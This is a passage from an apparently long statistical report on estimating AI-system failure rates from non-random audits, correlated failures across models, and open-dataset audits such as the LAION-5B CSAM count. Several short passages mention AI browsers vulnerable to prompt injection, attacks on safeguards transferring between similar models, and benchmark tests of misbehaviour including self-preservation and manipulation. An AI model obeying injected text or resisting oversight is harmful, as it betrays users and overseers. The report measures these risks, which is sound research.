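0.5 − *p* = 0.4 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.31, or 63 failing systems. If ρ is −0.2, *p* is about 0.69, or 137 failing systems. A correlation is hard to picture, so for each value of ρ the table gives the chance that a failing system is audited and the chance that a sound one is.

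| Correlation between being audited and failing | Share of failing systems audited | Share of sound systems audited | Failing systems out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 100% | 11% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 15% | 63 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 17% | 80 |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 100 |
| −0.1 | 17% | 25% | 120 |
| −0.2 | 15% | 32% | 137 |
| −0.67 | 11% | 100% | 180 |

The top and bottom rows are Manski's worst cases, which require auditors to have found every failing system in the market, or every sound one. A correlation of 0.2 only requires failing systems to be about twice as likely to be audited as sound ones, which seems plausible if auditors respond to complaints.

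A regulator cannot calculate ρ from the audit results alone. Meng points out that everyone in a sample has been sampled, so the sample contains no direct information about how inclusion relates to the outcome. The correlation can be calculated only once the true result is known, as it is after an election. Meng calculated it for a large survey conducted before the 2016 US presidential election and suggested using the results to judge later polls. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same formula to the 2024 election. A regulator could learn ρ for one sector by eventually auditing every AI system in it, though the value might differ in other sectors.

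### Why more audits of the same kind don't help much

Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, with a typical size of about 1/√(*N* − 1), where *N* is the size of the population. For 200 systems, ρ is typically about 0.07, which produces an error of about seven percentage points. For 20,000 systems, it is about 0.007. If auditors choose systems in some other way, ρ does not necessarily shrink as the market grows.

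Now suppose that the market has 20,000 systems, that auditors examine 4,000 and find that half of them fail, and that ρ is still 0.2. The true failure rate is still 31%, so the estimate is again 19 points too high. But the usual 95% margin of error, which assumes random selection, has fallen from about 15 points to 1.5. Both intervals exclude the true rate, but the larger study's narrower interval makes its wrong estimate look much more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

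Auditing a larger share of the same market reduces the error, but slowly. If ρ stayed at 0.2, doubling the audits from 40 to 80 would reduce the error from 19 points to 11, and 160 audits would still leave an error of about 5 points.

Meng also calculates that a random sample of size roughly *f*/((1 − *f*)ρ²) would have the same average squared error, so the 40 audits are about as accurate as six random ones. In the 2016 election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support was about −0.005. Even this small correlation made an estimate from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

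Other researchers used the formula to criticise a very large Facebook survey about COVID-19. Reinhart and Tibshirani, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that the formula applies only to estimates of a population average and leaves no room for measurement error. Measurement error does matter for audits, which is why the example uses the corrected figure of 20 failures. The limit to averages is more encouraging, because *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) concludes that large self-selected surveys can mislead about overall rates and still reveal relative patterns. For example, if audits overstate the failure rate to the same extent every year, they can still show whether it is rising.

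### Reweighting by what is known about each system

Analysts often try to remove selection effects by adjusting for traits observable in every system, such as the developer's size, the type of product or whether the weights are open. Suppose large developers make 50 of the 200 systems and small developers make 150. Auditors examined 30 systems from large developers, and 12 failed (40%). They examined 10 from small developers, and 8 failed (80%). Each audited system from a large developer then represents 50/30, or about 1.7, systems, and each one from a small developer represents 150/10, or 15. The weighted estimate is 20 + 120 = 140 failing systems, compared with 100 if every audit counts equally.

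This calculation is correct, apart from chance error, if two conditions hold. First, among systems with the same recorded traits, the audited and unaudited ones must fail equally often, which statisticians call *missing at random*. Second, systems with every combination of traits must have some chance of being audited. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that the second condition is rarely reasonable when people decide which cases to examine, because they never select some kinds of case.

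If 40 of the small developers' systems run inside companies that do not allow auditors, reweighting cannot make up for the missing audits. The analyst can still reweight the other 160 systems, which gives 20 + 88 = 108 failures, and use worst-case bounds of 0 and 40 failures for the rest. The total is then between 108 and 148.

Even when both conditions hold, reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few audits. In the example, one more failure among the ten systems from small developers would add 15 to the estimated total. Meng shows that unequal weights also magnify any remaining selection bias. These weights multiply it by about 1.6, so reweighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation between selection and failure by about two-fifths or more. Analysts usually calculate the "effective sample size" of weighted data by adjusting only for the unequal weights, and *Nonprobability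 Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this does not account for remaining selection bias.

### When auditors know more than the records show

The missing-at-random assumption is most doubtful when auditors choose systems using information that nobody records. An inspector may, for example, choose a system after hearing a rumour from an engineer or seeing a demonstration go badly. That system can then be more likely to fail than an unaudited one that looks identical in the data.

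*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation using the example of bail. Courts learn whether defendants would commit crimes while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that are not in the file. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) lists government inspections and tax audits among the fields with the same problem. It deals mainly with medical tests, and notes that without further assumptions the untested patients "could all have the disease or never have the disease". *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes how the problem affects tests of AI, since the data for judging a new system come from the human decisions it is supposed to improve.

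Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and has an algorithm jail some of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the crime rate among those still free with the rate among defendants the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair if courts assign cases to judges at random. It can show which decision rule works better, but not whether defendants whom even the most lenient judge jailed would have committed crimes if released.

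### Heckman's selection model

To estimate the failure rate of systems that nobody would audit, an analyst has to extrapolate. The economist James Heckman published the standard way of doing so in the 1970s. In a version for audits, there is one equation for selection and one for failure:

a system is audited if *a*·*x* + *g*·*z* + *u* > 0

a system fails if *b*·*x* + *e* > 0

The recorded traits are *x*, while *u* and *e* stand for everything unrecorded that affects auditing and failure, respectively. Under the model's assumptions, *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If rumours of trouble attract auditors, *r* is positive. The variable *z* affects whether a system is audited and is connected with failure only through the audit.

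The model works by comparing audited systems that had different chances of being audited. If a system was very likely to be audited, the fact that an audit took place says little about *u*. If it was unlikely to be audited, something unrecorded probably attracted the auditors, so *u* is probably large, and if *r* is positive, *e* is probably large too. In Heckman's original model, where the outcome is a number such as a wage, the average of *e* among selected cases is

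*r* × σ × φ(*k*)/Φ(*k*), with *k* = *a*·*x* + *g*·*z*

Here σ is the standard deviation of *e*, φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *k*. The analyst estimates *k* from the record of who was selected, then removes the selection effect by adding φ(*k*)/Φ(*k*) to the equation for the outcome.

The numbers from the reweighting example can illustrate the role of *z*. Suppose now that the 50 and 150 systems differ only in which regional office handles them, and that the allocation has nothing to do with safety. The first office is well staffed. It audits 60% of its systems and finds that 40% of those fail. The second office audits only 7% and finds that 80% of those fail. Since the two groups should be equally safe, both offices probably start with the most suspicious systems, and the first gets much further down the list.

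Even worst-case bounds become narrower if the two groups are assumed to have the same failure rate. In the first group, 12 of the 50 systems are known to fail and 20 are unaudited, so the rate is between 24% and 64%. In the second group, it is between 5% and 99%. A shared rate must lie within both ranges, so the market has between 48 and 128 failing systems in total. Manski calls this an intersection bound.

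Heckman's model produces a single total, about 53, but that total depends on assuming a normal distribution. If both offices rank systems in the same way, the systems that only the first office reached fail at a rate of about 35%. If the systems that neither office would have reached also fail at that rate, the total is 76, which fits the data as well as 53 does.

Reweighting the same audits gave an estimate of 140, which is outside the intersection bounds. Either 140 or 53 could be closer to the truth, depending on whether the difference between the groups is related to safety, as the developer's size might be, or unrelated to it, as an office's staffing might be. The audit results are not enough to determine which kind of difference it is.

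Heckman's model can still produce an estimate without any *z*, but then only the assumed shape of the equations and distributions separates selection from failure. Balachandar and colleagues describe the model as "only weakly identified" in that case, and say it may not recover the right answer when the outcome is yes or no, as it is here.

### What could serve as *z* for AI systems?

Most factors that affect whether an AI system is audited, such as fame and complaints, are also related to its safety. Openness is another factor, because developers can add fewer safeguards around a model that anyone can download and modify. If a law requires audits of certain products, their developers have a reason to make them safer before the audit.

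The most promising candidates for *z* come from how audit offices work. If a regulator assigned systems to inspectors in rotation and some inspectors opened full audits more often than others, the inspector's identity could serve as *z*. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* analyses this kind of data and shows when it yields an exact answer and when it yields only bounds. A backlog could also serve if some systems went unaudited only because staff were busy in the month of release, provided developers could not time their releases to busy months.

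New York's hiring law may have created such a variable by accident, because the city's helpline failed to pass on most of the state auditors' test complaints. If whether a complaint was lost depended only on who answered the phone, employers named in lost complaints would be as likely to break the law as those named in complaints that got through. But comparing the two groups would cover only the few employers that someone had complained about.

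For the most advanced models, there is probably no suitable variable, because a developer's decision to allow an outside audit depends on what it already knows about the model. The same is true of systems that companies use only internally.

Balachandar and colleagues instead use other kinds of outside knowledge. One is the overall prevalence of a disease, which public health agencies have often estimated. Another is that a particular trait affects the decision to test only through the patient's risk. A patient's height, for example, may be related to cancer, but doctors should not test tall people more often than equally high-risk short people. In simulations, adding each kind of knowledge to the model generally made its estimates more precise and accurate. But nobody has measured the prevalence of failures across AI systems, and auditors' choices vary so much that it is hard to name a trait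 that affects them only through risk.

Auditing a random sample of the unaudited systems is a more reliable solution. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) applies a similar approach to 35,618 job advertisements that a language model had sorted into remote and other jobs. The model rarely mislabelled an ordinary job as remote, so it would have seemed highly accurate to anyone who checked only the advertisements it flagged. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. This made the estimated pay difference between remote and other jobs nearly 40% too small, and labelling more advertisements would not have fixed the error. Farahat corrected the estimate by checking a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged advertisements, without having to model why the labelling errors occurred.

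### Sensitivity analysis and incident data

Without random audits, an analyst can ask how strong a selection effect would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes two such tests for databases of AI incidents. Both address the conclusion that failures lead to harm more often in systems with more automation, but the paper does not apply either test to real data.

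Manski's bounds can test whether unreported incidents could explain a difference between two groups. Suppose 1,000 highly automated systems have 30 recorded incidents and 1,000 less automated systems have 10, a ratio of three to one. If a quarter of all incidents went unreported, about 13 are missing. Even if all 13 involved the less automated systems, the highly automated ones would still have more. If a third went unreported, 20 are missing, and the difference could disappear. If half went unreported, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 7. News-based databases probably miss far more than a third of incidents, so a threefold difference in their records would not show which group had more incidents without some assumption about which incidents go unreported.

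The other test is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017 for medical studies. It concerns a hidden factor that makes systems both more likely to be highly automated and more likely to cause harm, such as a company's appetite for risk. If the observed risk ratio is *RR*, such a factor can explain the whole association only if its own risk ratios with automation and with harm are both at least

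*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

or if one is smaller and the other larger still. For a ratio of 3 this is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. Few hidden factors are likely to be that strong, so the finding looks robust.

But the E-value assumes that the data record harm equally well in both groups, and the main problem with incident databases is that they may not. If journalists are three times as likely to report an incident when the system acted without human approval, the database will show a ratio of 3 even if automation makes no difference. The E-value of 5.4 therefore greatly overstates how strong a reporting bias would have to be to produce that ratio. Incident databases also lack the denominators that a risk ratio requires.

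### Wide bounds or a single estimate?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish wide bounds or make enough assumptions to get a single number. Manski argues that researchers who report single numbers often show "incredible certitude". Journals and the public reward strong findings, so researchers tend to assume more than they can defend. People with different beliefs can still agree on bounds that rest on weak assumptions. A developer and its critics might never agree on whether audited systems are typical, but both can accept that between 20 and 180 of the 200 fail.

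An obvious objection is that such a wide range is useless. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis in their 1954 review of the Kinsey report on male sexual behaviour, but Cochran later judged the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, so they don't show whether the treatment works at all.

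Guido Imbens makes a subtler criticism in *Instrumental Variables* (2014). He calls Manski's approach "principled and coherent" but warns that bounds alone can hide relevant information. Two data sets can give the same bounds for the whole population even though only one contains clear evidence about part of it. Imbens would report both the bounds and the estimate for the part that the data describe well. Manski replies that researchers who concentrate on that part "sacrifice relevance for certitude", like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Imbens's advice seems right for audits. The finding that half of the 40 audited systems fail is useful to the people who use them, as long as nobody mistakes it for the failure rate of the market.

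Wide bounds need not prevent a decision either. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest *maximum regret*, the largest amount by which it could turn out worse than the best alternative. Suppose a regulator can check all 160 unaudited systems at a cost of 1 unit each, and every failing system left in use does 4 units of harm. If none of them fails, checking wastes 160 units. If all fail, not checking saves 160 units but does 640 units of harm, a net loss of 480. Checking has the smaller maximum regret, so the regulator should check them, even with no idea of the failure rate.

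A single estimate can lead to a worse decision if its assumptions are fragile. In the example with two offices, Heckman's model estimated 53 failing systems, 33 of them unaudited. Checking would then prevent 132 units of harm at a cost of 160, and so would not be worthwhile. But if the failure rate stays at 35% further down the list, 56 unaudited systems fail, and checking prevents 224 units. The decision depends entirely on the shape of a distribution that nobody can observe. With the intersection bounds of 48 and 128 failing systems, the maximum regret is 48 units for checking and 272 for not checking, which again favours checking.

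Minimising maximum regret has its own weakness, because it depends on the extremes of the range however improbable they are. The first calculation depends on the possibility that all 160 unaudited systems fail, which few people would believe. Someone with good reason to think the true number is near the bottom of the range should use that knowledge, and Manski accepts that a decision-maker who can put credible probabilities on the possibilities may do so. He also describes the choices that minimise maximum regret as reasonable rather than optimal. When an analyst publishes the bounds, a best estimate and the assumption that connects them, a regulator can see whether the decision would change if that assumption were wrong.

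## When does a failure in one system predict the same failure in another?

Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents in July 2026 by following up a similar disclosure from OpenAI, so a failure in one developer's systems was a good clue to failures in another's. The strength of such a clue depends on how common the failure is and how strongly the systems are related.

Suppose that a share *p* of systems has a certain failure, and that the results for two systems have correlation *r*, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 that they always fail together. If one of them fails, the probability that the other fails too is

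*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

If half of the 200 systems fail, as estimated earlier, and the correlation is 0.5, a failure in one system raises the probability of failure in another from 50% to 75%. With the same correlation, the probability of a rare failure rises from 1% to about 50%. For a failure that 95% of systems have, it rises only to 97.5%, so the audit adds little to what the prevalence already implies.

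### Why systems fail alike

Most of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a safety regression in one model could affect every product that depends on it, but also note that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Still, auditing a model is not enough to predict how each product behaves. HubSpot's Breeze agents use only OpenAI models, but they work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere. Nine of the agents also let customers choose between different developers' models, so two customers of the same product may face different failures.

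Agents built on different models can still share a failure through another component. Twenty of the agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, and a weakness in the protocol could affect all of them. Products can also share a failure because they do the same job. Any agent that reads untrusted web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which text on a page acts as an instruction to the agent. Security researchers found that two AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon, were vulnerable to it.

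Developers that share no components may still train on many of the same web pages and use similar methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that the known reasons for misalignment, such as rewards that don't capture what the developer wants, are not specific to one company's training. It therefore treats a serious case of misalignment in any developer's model as evidence about other developers' models, and recommends that developers explain why they don't expect the same problem in their own.

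Developers who rely on the same tests tend to fix the same failures and overlook the same ones. This may have happened in face recognition, where NIST long neglected demographic differences. In 2019, it studied these differences in 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry's, and found the large gaps described earlier.

Systems sometimes share a failure just because the problem is hard. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers work separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if the failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also had many failures in common.

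### Errors that language models share

The largest studies of shared failure in language models look at wrong answers, not breaches of safety standards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged over pairs of models, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

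When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed. For two models from the same company, both one standard deviation less accurate than average, the estimate is about 54%.

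Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting developers or model families may overstate a group's diversity.

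The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how much of this agreement comes from the models themselves. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is mistaken, two models that answer correctly will be marked as making the same error. This could also partly explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. Since the measure only includes questions that both models got wrong, an auditor cannot use it to estimate how often one model fails when another does.

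*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 tasks in game-making software, with 16 attempts at each task, and counted a task as solved if a model passed most of its attempts. The five best models had nearly identical average pass rates of about 51%. All five solved 27 of the tasks, and all five failed another 26. If their successes had been unrelated, each of those numbers would have been about 3. Simulated models with identical abilities all solved about 37 tasks and all failed about 37, so the real models differed by more than chance. The five models therefore shared many failures, but their similar pass rates were a poor guide to which tasks each would fail.

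Studies also disagree about whether better models fail more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scored how often programs by different models failed on the same inputs, where 0 means no more often than chance. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, and the most similar, two weaker models, scored 2.40. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Stronger models may fail together on fewer problems but still give matching wrong answers when they do.

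Some very high correlations between models' errors partly result from how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests shared training data and similar training from human feedback as causes. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three forecasters who always said about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

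### Which safety failures are widespread?

A few recent studies have run the same safety tests on many developers' models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 conversations designed to elicit misbehaviour. A Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores. Claude models took the top two places, but a check found little sign that the scorer favoured other Claude models.

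Weakness against adversarial users was the most widespread problem. Robustness, which includes resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, was the lowest of six category scores for 14 of the 24 models, including the three best. A model's lowest score isn't necessarily a bad one, though, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet still averaged 4.03 on robustness. Nearly all the models did well at refusing to produce harmful content when nobody was trying to get around their safeguards, with an average of 4.65. Privacy scores varied far more, from 1.22 for Mistral Large to 5.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so an auditor who finds a privacy failure in one developer's model has little reason to assume that every other developer's model has it too.

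*DeepSight* (2026), using other tests, reports that 14 models behaved safely an average of 18.8% of the time on a manipulation test, where five scored below 5%, and 46% of the time on an honesty test. Petrova and Burden also found non-manipulation the hardest of their six categories on average, but their best model scored 4.87 out of 5 on it. Whether a failure looks nearly universal can depend on how hard the test is.

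Attacks on safeguards often carry over from one model to another. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the more structure two models share, the more attacks carry over between them. A successful attack on one model is therefore a reason to check the models most similar to it in structure first.

Different kinds of failure also tend to occur in the same models. Petrova and Burden found that a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation across the 37 behaviours they tested, so a bad result on one behaviour is some evidence of bad results on others. The main exception was self-preservation, which was only weakly related to the rest. They tested fewer models than behaviours, so this pattern may not be stable.

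### What correlated audits are worth

Correlation makes an audit more informative about a system's close relatives, but it makes a group of related audits less informative about everything else. Suppose that *n* audit results each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the results were independent, the part in square brackets would be 1. The *n* results are therefore worth only as many independent ones as

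*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The effective sample size of a group of correlated systems is the number of independent systems that would provide as much information. If the correlation between any two systems is 0.5, auditing 20 of them gives an effective sample size of 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. Auditing 200 would raise this only to 1.99, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, and that limit is 2 here.

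The formula matters most when the audited systems share something that the rest of the market lacks. If 20 audited products all run on one company's model, they provide about as much evidence as two independent audits would about products that run on other models. They are much stronger evidence about other products that run on the same model. If the 20 were spread over five unrelated families of models, with four in each, they would be equivalent to 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 8, independent audits. A random sample of the whole market avoids the problem because it tends to include each family in proportion to its size.

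Nobody seems to have measured *r* for safety failures across the market, but there are estimates for AI judges (models that grade or label text). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs related in meaning, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

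Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Such equivalents are approximate because, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, the formula for them is exact for raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. These correlations matter for audits that use AI judges, since several judges that approve the same response may all be making the same mistake.

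### Predicting a system that nobody has audited

A hierarchical model uses these relationships to make predictions. It represents a system's result as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the developer, an adjustment for the base model and a remainder specific to the product. The prediction for an unaudited system is the overall average plus whichever adjustments can be estimated from earlier audits.

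*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) used 166 runs by coding agents to test whether an agent's success rate can be predicted from other runs that share its base model or its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. For 36 new combinations of a model and a scaffold that had each appeared in other runs, the predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 19.3 points for guessing the overall average. Averaging the same model's other runs did as well, with an error of 7.2 points, so most of the useful information came from the base model. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared in other runs, the prediction error rose to 11.2 points. These results concern coding ability, and a product's safety may depend more on the safeguards around the model.

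Petrova and Burden's results show how the calculation works for safety. Each model's pass rate is the share of conversations in which it scored at least 4. The nine developers' average pass rates range from 45.5% for Mistral to 86.6% for Anthropic, and the average across developers is about 65%. A standard analysis of variance puts the standard deviation between developers at about 12 points and the standard deviation between models from the same developer at about 6.5. For a new model from a developer with *n* tested models, the prediction is

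overall average + *w* × (developer's average − overall average)

where *w* = *n* / (*n* + 6.5²/12²)

Mistral has three tested models, so *w*, the weight on its own average, is about 0.9. The prediction for a fourth model is 47%, slightly closer to the overall average than Mistral's own average is, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 63%. For a developer with no tested models, *w* is zero and the prediction is the overall average of 65%, with an interval from about 31% to 98%. That interval is wider than the range among the 24 tested models, 43% to 90%.

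The second interval is so wide because the nine developers differ a lot from one another and are too few to show how much developers in general differ. The true standard deviation between developers could be anywhere from about 8 to 24 points. Testing a hundred more Mistral models would narrow the interval for the next Mistral model but would barely narrow the interval for an untested developer. The calculation also assumes that untested developers resemble tested ones, which is doubtful because Petrova and Burden chose widely used models.

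Part of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral may reflect how advanced their models were rather than who developed them, since Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's general alignment score and its capabilities. OpenAI's models ranged from 64% for GPT-4o to 87% for the much newer GPT-5.2, so an auditor who predicted the new model's score from the old one's would have been far too pessimistic. Hierarchical models also cannot make up for missing comparisons. If auditors used one test for some developers and an unrelated test for the others, a hierarchical model would still rank them all, but the ranking would depend on that model's assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI leaderboards.

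### What happened with face analysis

Face analysis offers a rare chance to check such a prediction, because researchers audited products from three companies and later tested products from others. In 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software had to classify each face as male or female. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women and made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

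*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that nobody had audited had the same failure. The audited companies' error rates averaged 30% in 2017, which would have been a close prediction for Amazon and Kairos. More than a year later, the rates at those two companies averaged 27%. By then, the audited companies' average had fallen to 7.5% and no longer represented the others, so a prediction based on the newer and apparently better data would have been much too low.

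All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The researchers had not given the companies the photographs, but the published paper had enough detail to recreate the test, and IBM reported results from its own version. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this test. Other companies' systems had the same failure, probably because its causes were common to the industry, but each company had to make its own repairs. When products share a base model, one repair could fix many of them.

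This is only one case, and the two new companies were not a random sample. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because police were using its software. Nobody knows how either would have done in 2017, so they may have improved too.

The cause of the shared failure is also uncertain, because the companies did not say what data they had trained on. Unrepresentative training photographs are a likely cause. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two established test sets of photographs and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other were lighter-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first. The failures still differed between companies. Face++ misclassified just 0.7% of darker-skinned men, while IBM misclassified 12%, so one company's problem with darker-skinned women did not predict how another would do with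 darker-skinned men.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a third audit, conducted in October 2019, which tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had not covered Clarifai, and its accuracy at classifying gender was 19.1 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and Amazon had each been through a public audit and released a new version by then, and the largest gap between any two groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon.

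The improvement did not carry over to estimating people's ages, which the earlier audits had not tested. Microsoft and Amazon each had an accuracy gap of about 29 points between the groups they served best and worst, while Clarifai's gap was 11. Clarifai deserves little credit for its smaller gap, because it estimated age correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for Microsoft. Still, anyone who predicted the age gaps from the gender results would have wrongly expected Microsoft and Amazon to have smaller gaps than Clarifai.

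## What do open training datasets tell us about closed ones?

The companies in the face analysis audits never said what photographs they trained on, and many AI developers still keep their training data secret. But a few very large datasets are open, and researchers have searched some of them for illegal or private material. If closed datasets come from the same parts of the web, a failure in an open dataset is also evidence about the closed ones.

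The best-documented case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in image datasets scraped from the web. Possessing such images is illegal in most countries, so even one in a training dataset is a failure. It is harder to determine how many a dataset contains and what we can infer from that count about another dataset.

### The audit of LAION-5B

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion web images, with captions. Anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images first. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains that the links came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers trained several image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of the dataset.

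LAION had tried to filter out illegal images, but there were anecdotal reports that some had got through. Few people could check, because the law generally forbids searching for such images. In 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, found a way to count them without viewing or downloading any. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several methods, and Thiel explained how they fitted together in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

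The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes an image's fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. It accepted about five links a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the images most likely to match, judging by their captions and the scores LAION's own software had given them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may legally view such material, checked the matches and removed false ones. Thiel then searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA.

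PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already identified. To find new ones, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, and sent its top results to C3P. Thiel also compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). An exact fingerprint no longer matches after any change to the image, but the comparison is fast enough to cover billions of images.

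The audit confirmed just over 1,000 instances. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked no longer worked.

### A minimum, not a rate

Dividing Thiel's count by the size of the dataset gives about 0.17 instances per million images. Thiel looked where matches were most likely and checked only a small part of the rest, so this figure is not an estimate of prevalence. A targeted audit like this can prove that a failure exists and set a minimum for how often it occurs.

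If the dead links had once led to abuse images as often as the working links did, the original total would have been about 1,000/0.7, or 43% more than Thiel found. Thiel told Hendrix that abuse images probably disappear from the web faster than other images, which would raise the total further. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times the audit's count, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000.

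LAION withdrew the dataset just before the report was published and released a cleaned version in August 2024. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links. It had computed exact fingerprints for the images in early 2023, so it could compare them with lists of known images even if a link had since died. C3P's list matched 1,129 links, Thiel's matched 1,714, and one from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, matched 18. These total 2,861, so 625 matches must be repeats.

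This overlap allows a rough capture-recapture estimate. Thiel's list and C3P's must have between 607 and 625 links in common, depending on how the 18 are distributed. The two-list formula gives a total of about 3,100 to 3,200, some 900 more than LAION removed. The estimate is within the range Thiel guessed, but it deserves little weight. C3P helped check Thiel's findings, so the lists were not independent and the estimate is probably too low. But nobody reviewed all the images behind the matches, and any false positives would make the estimate too high.

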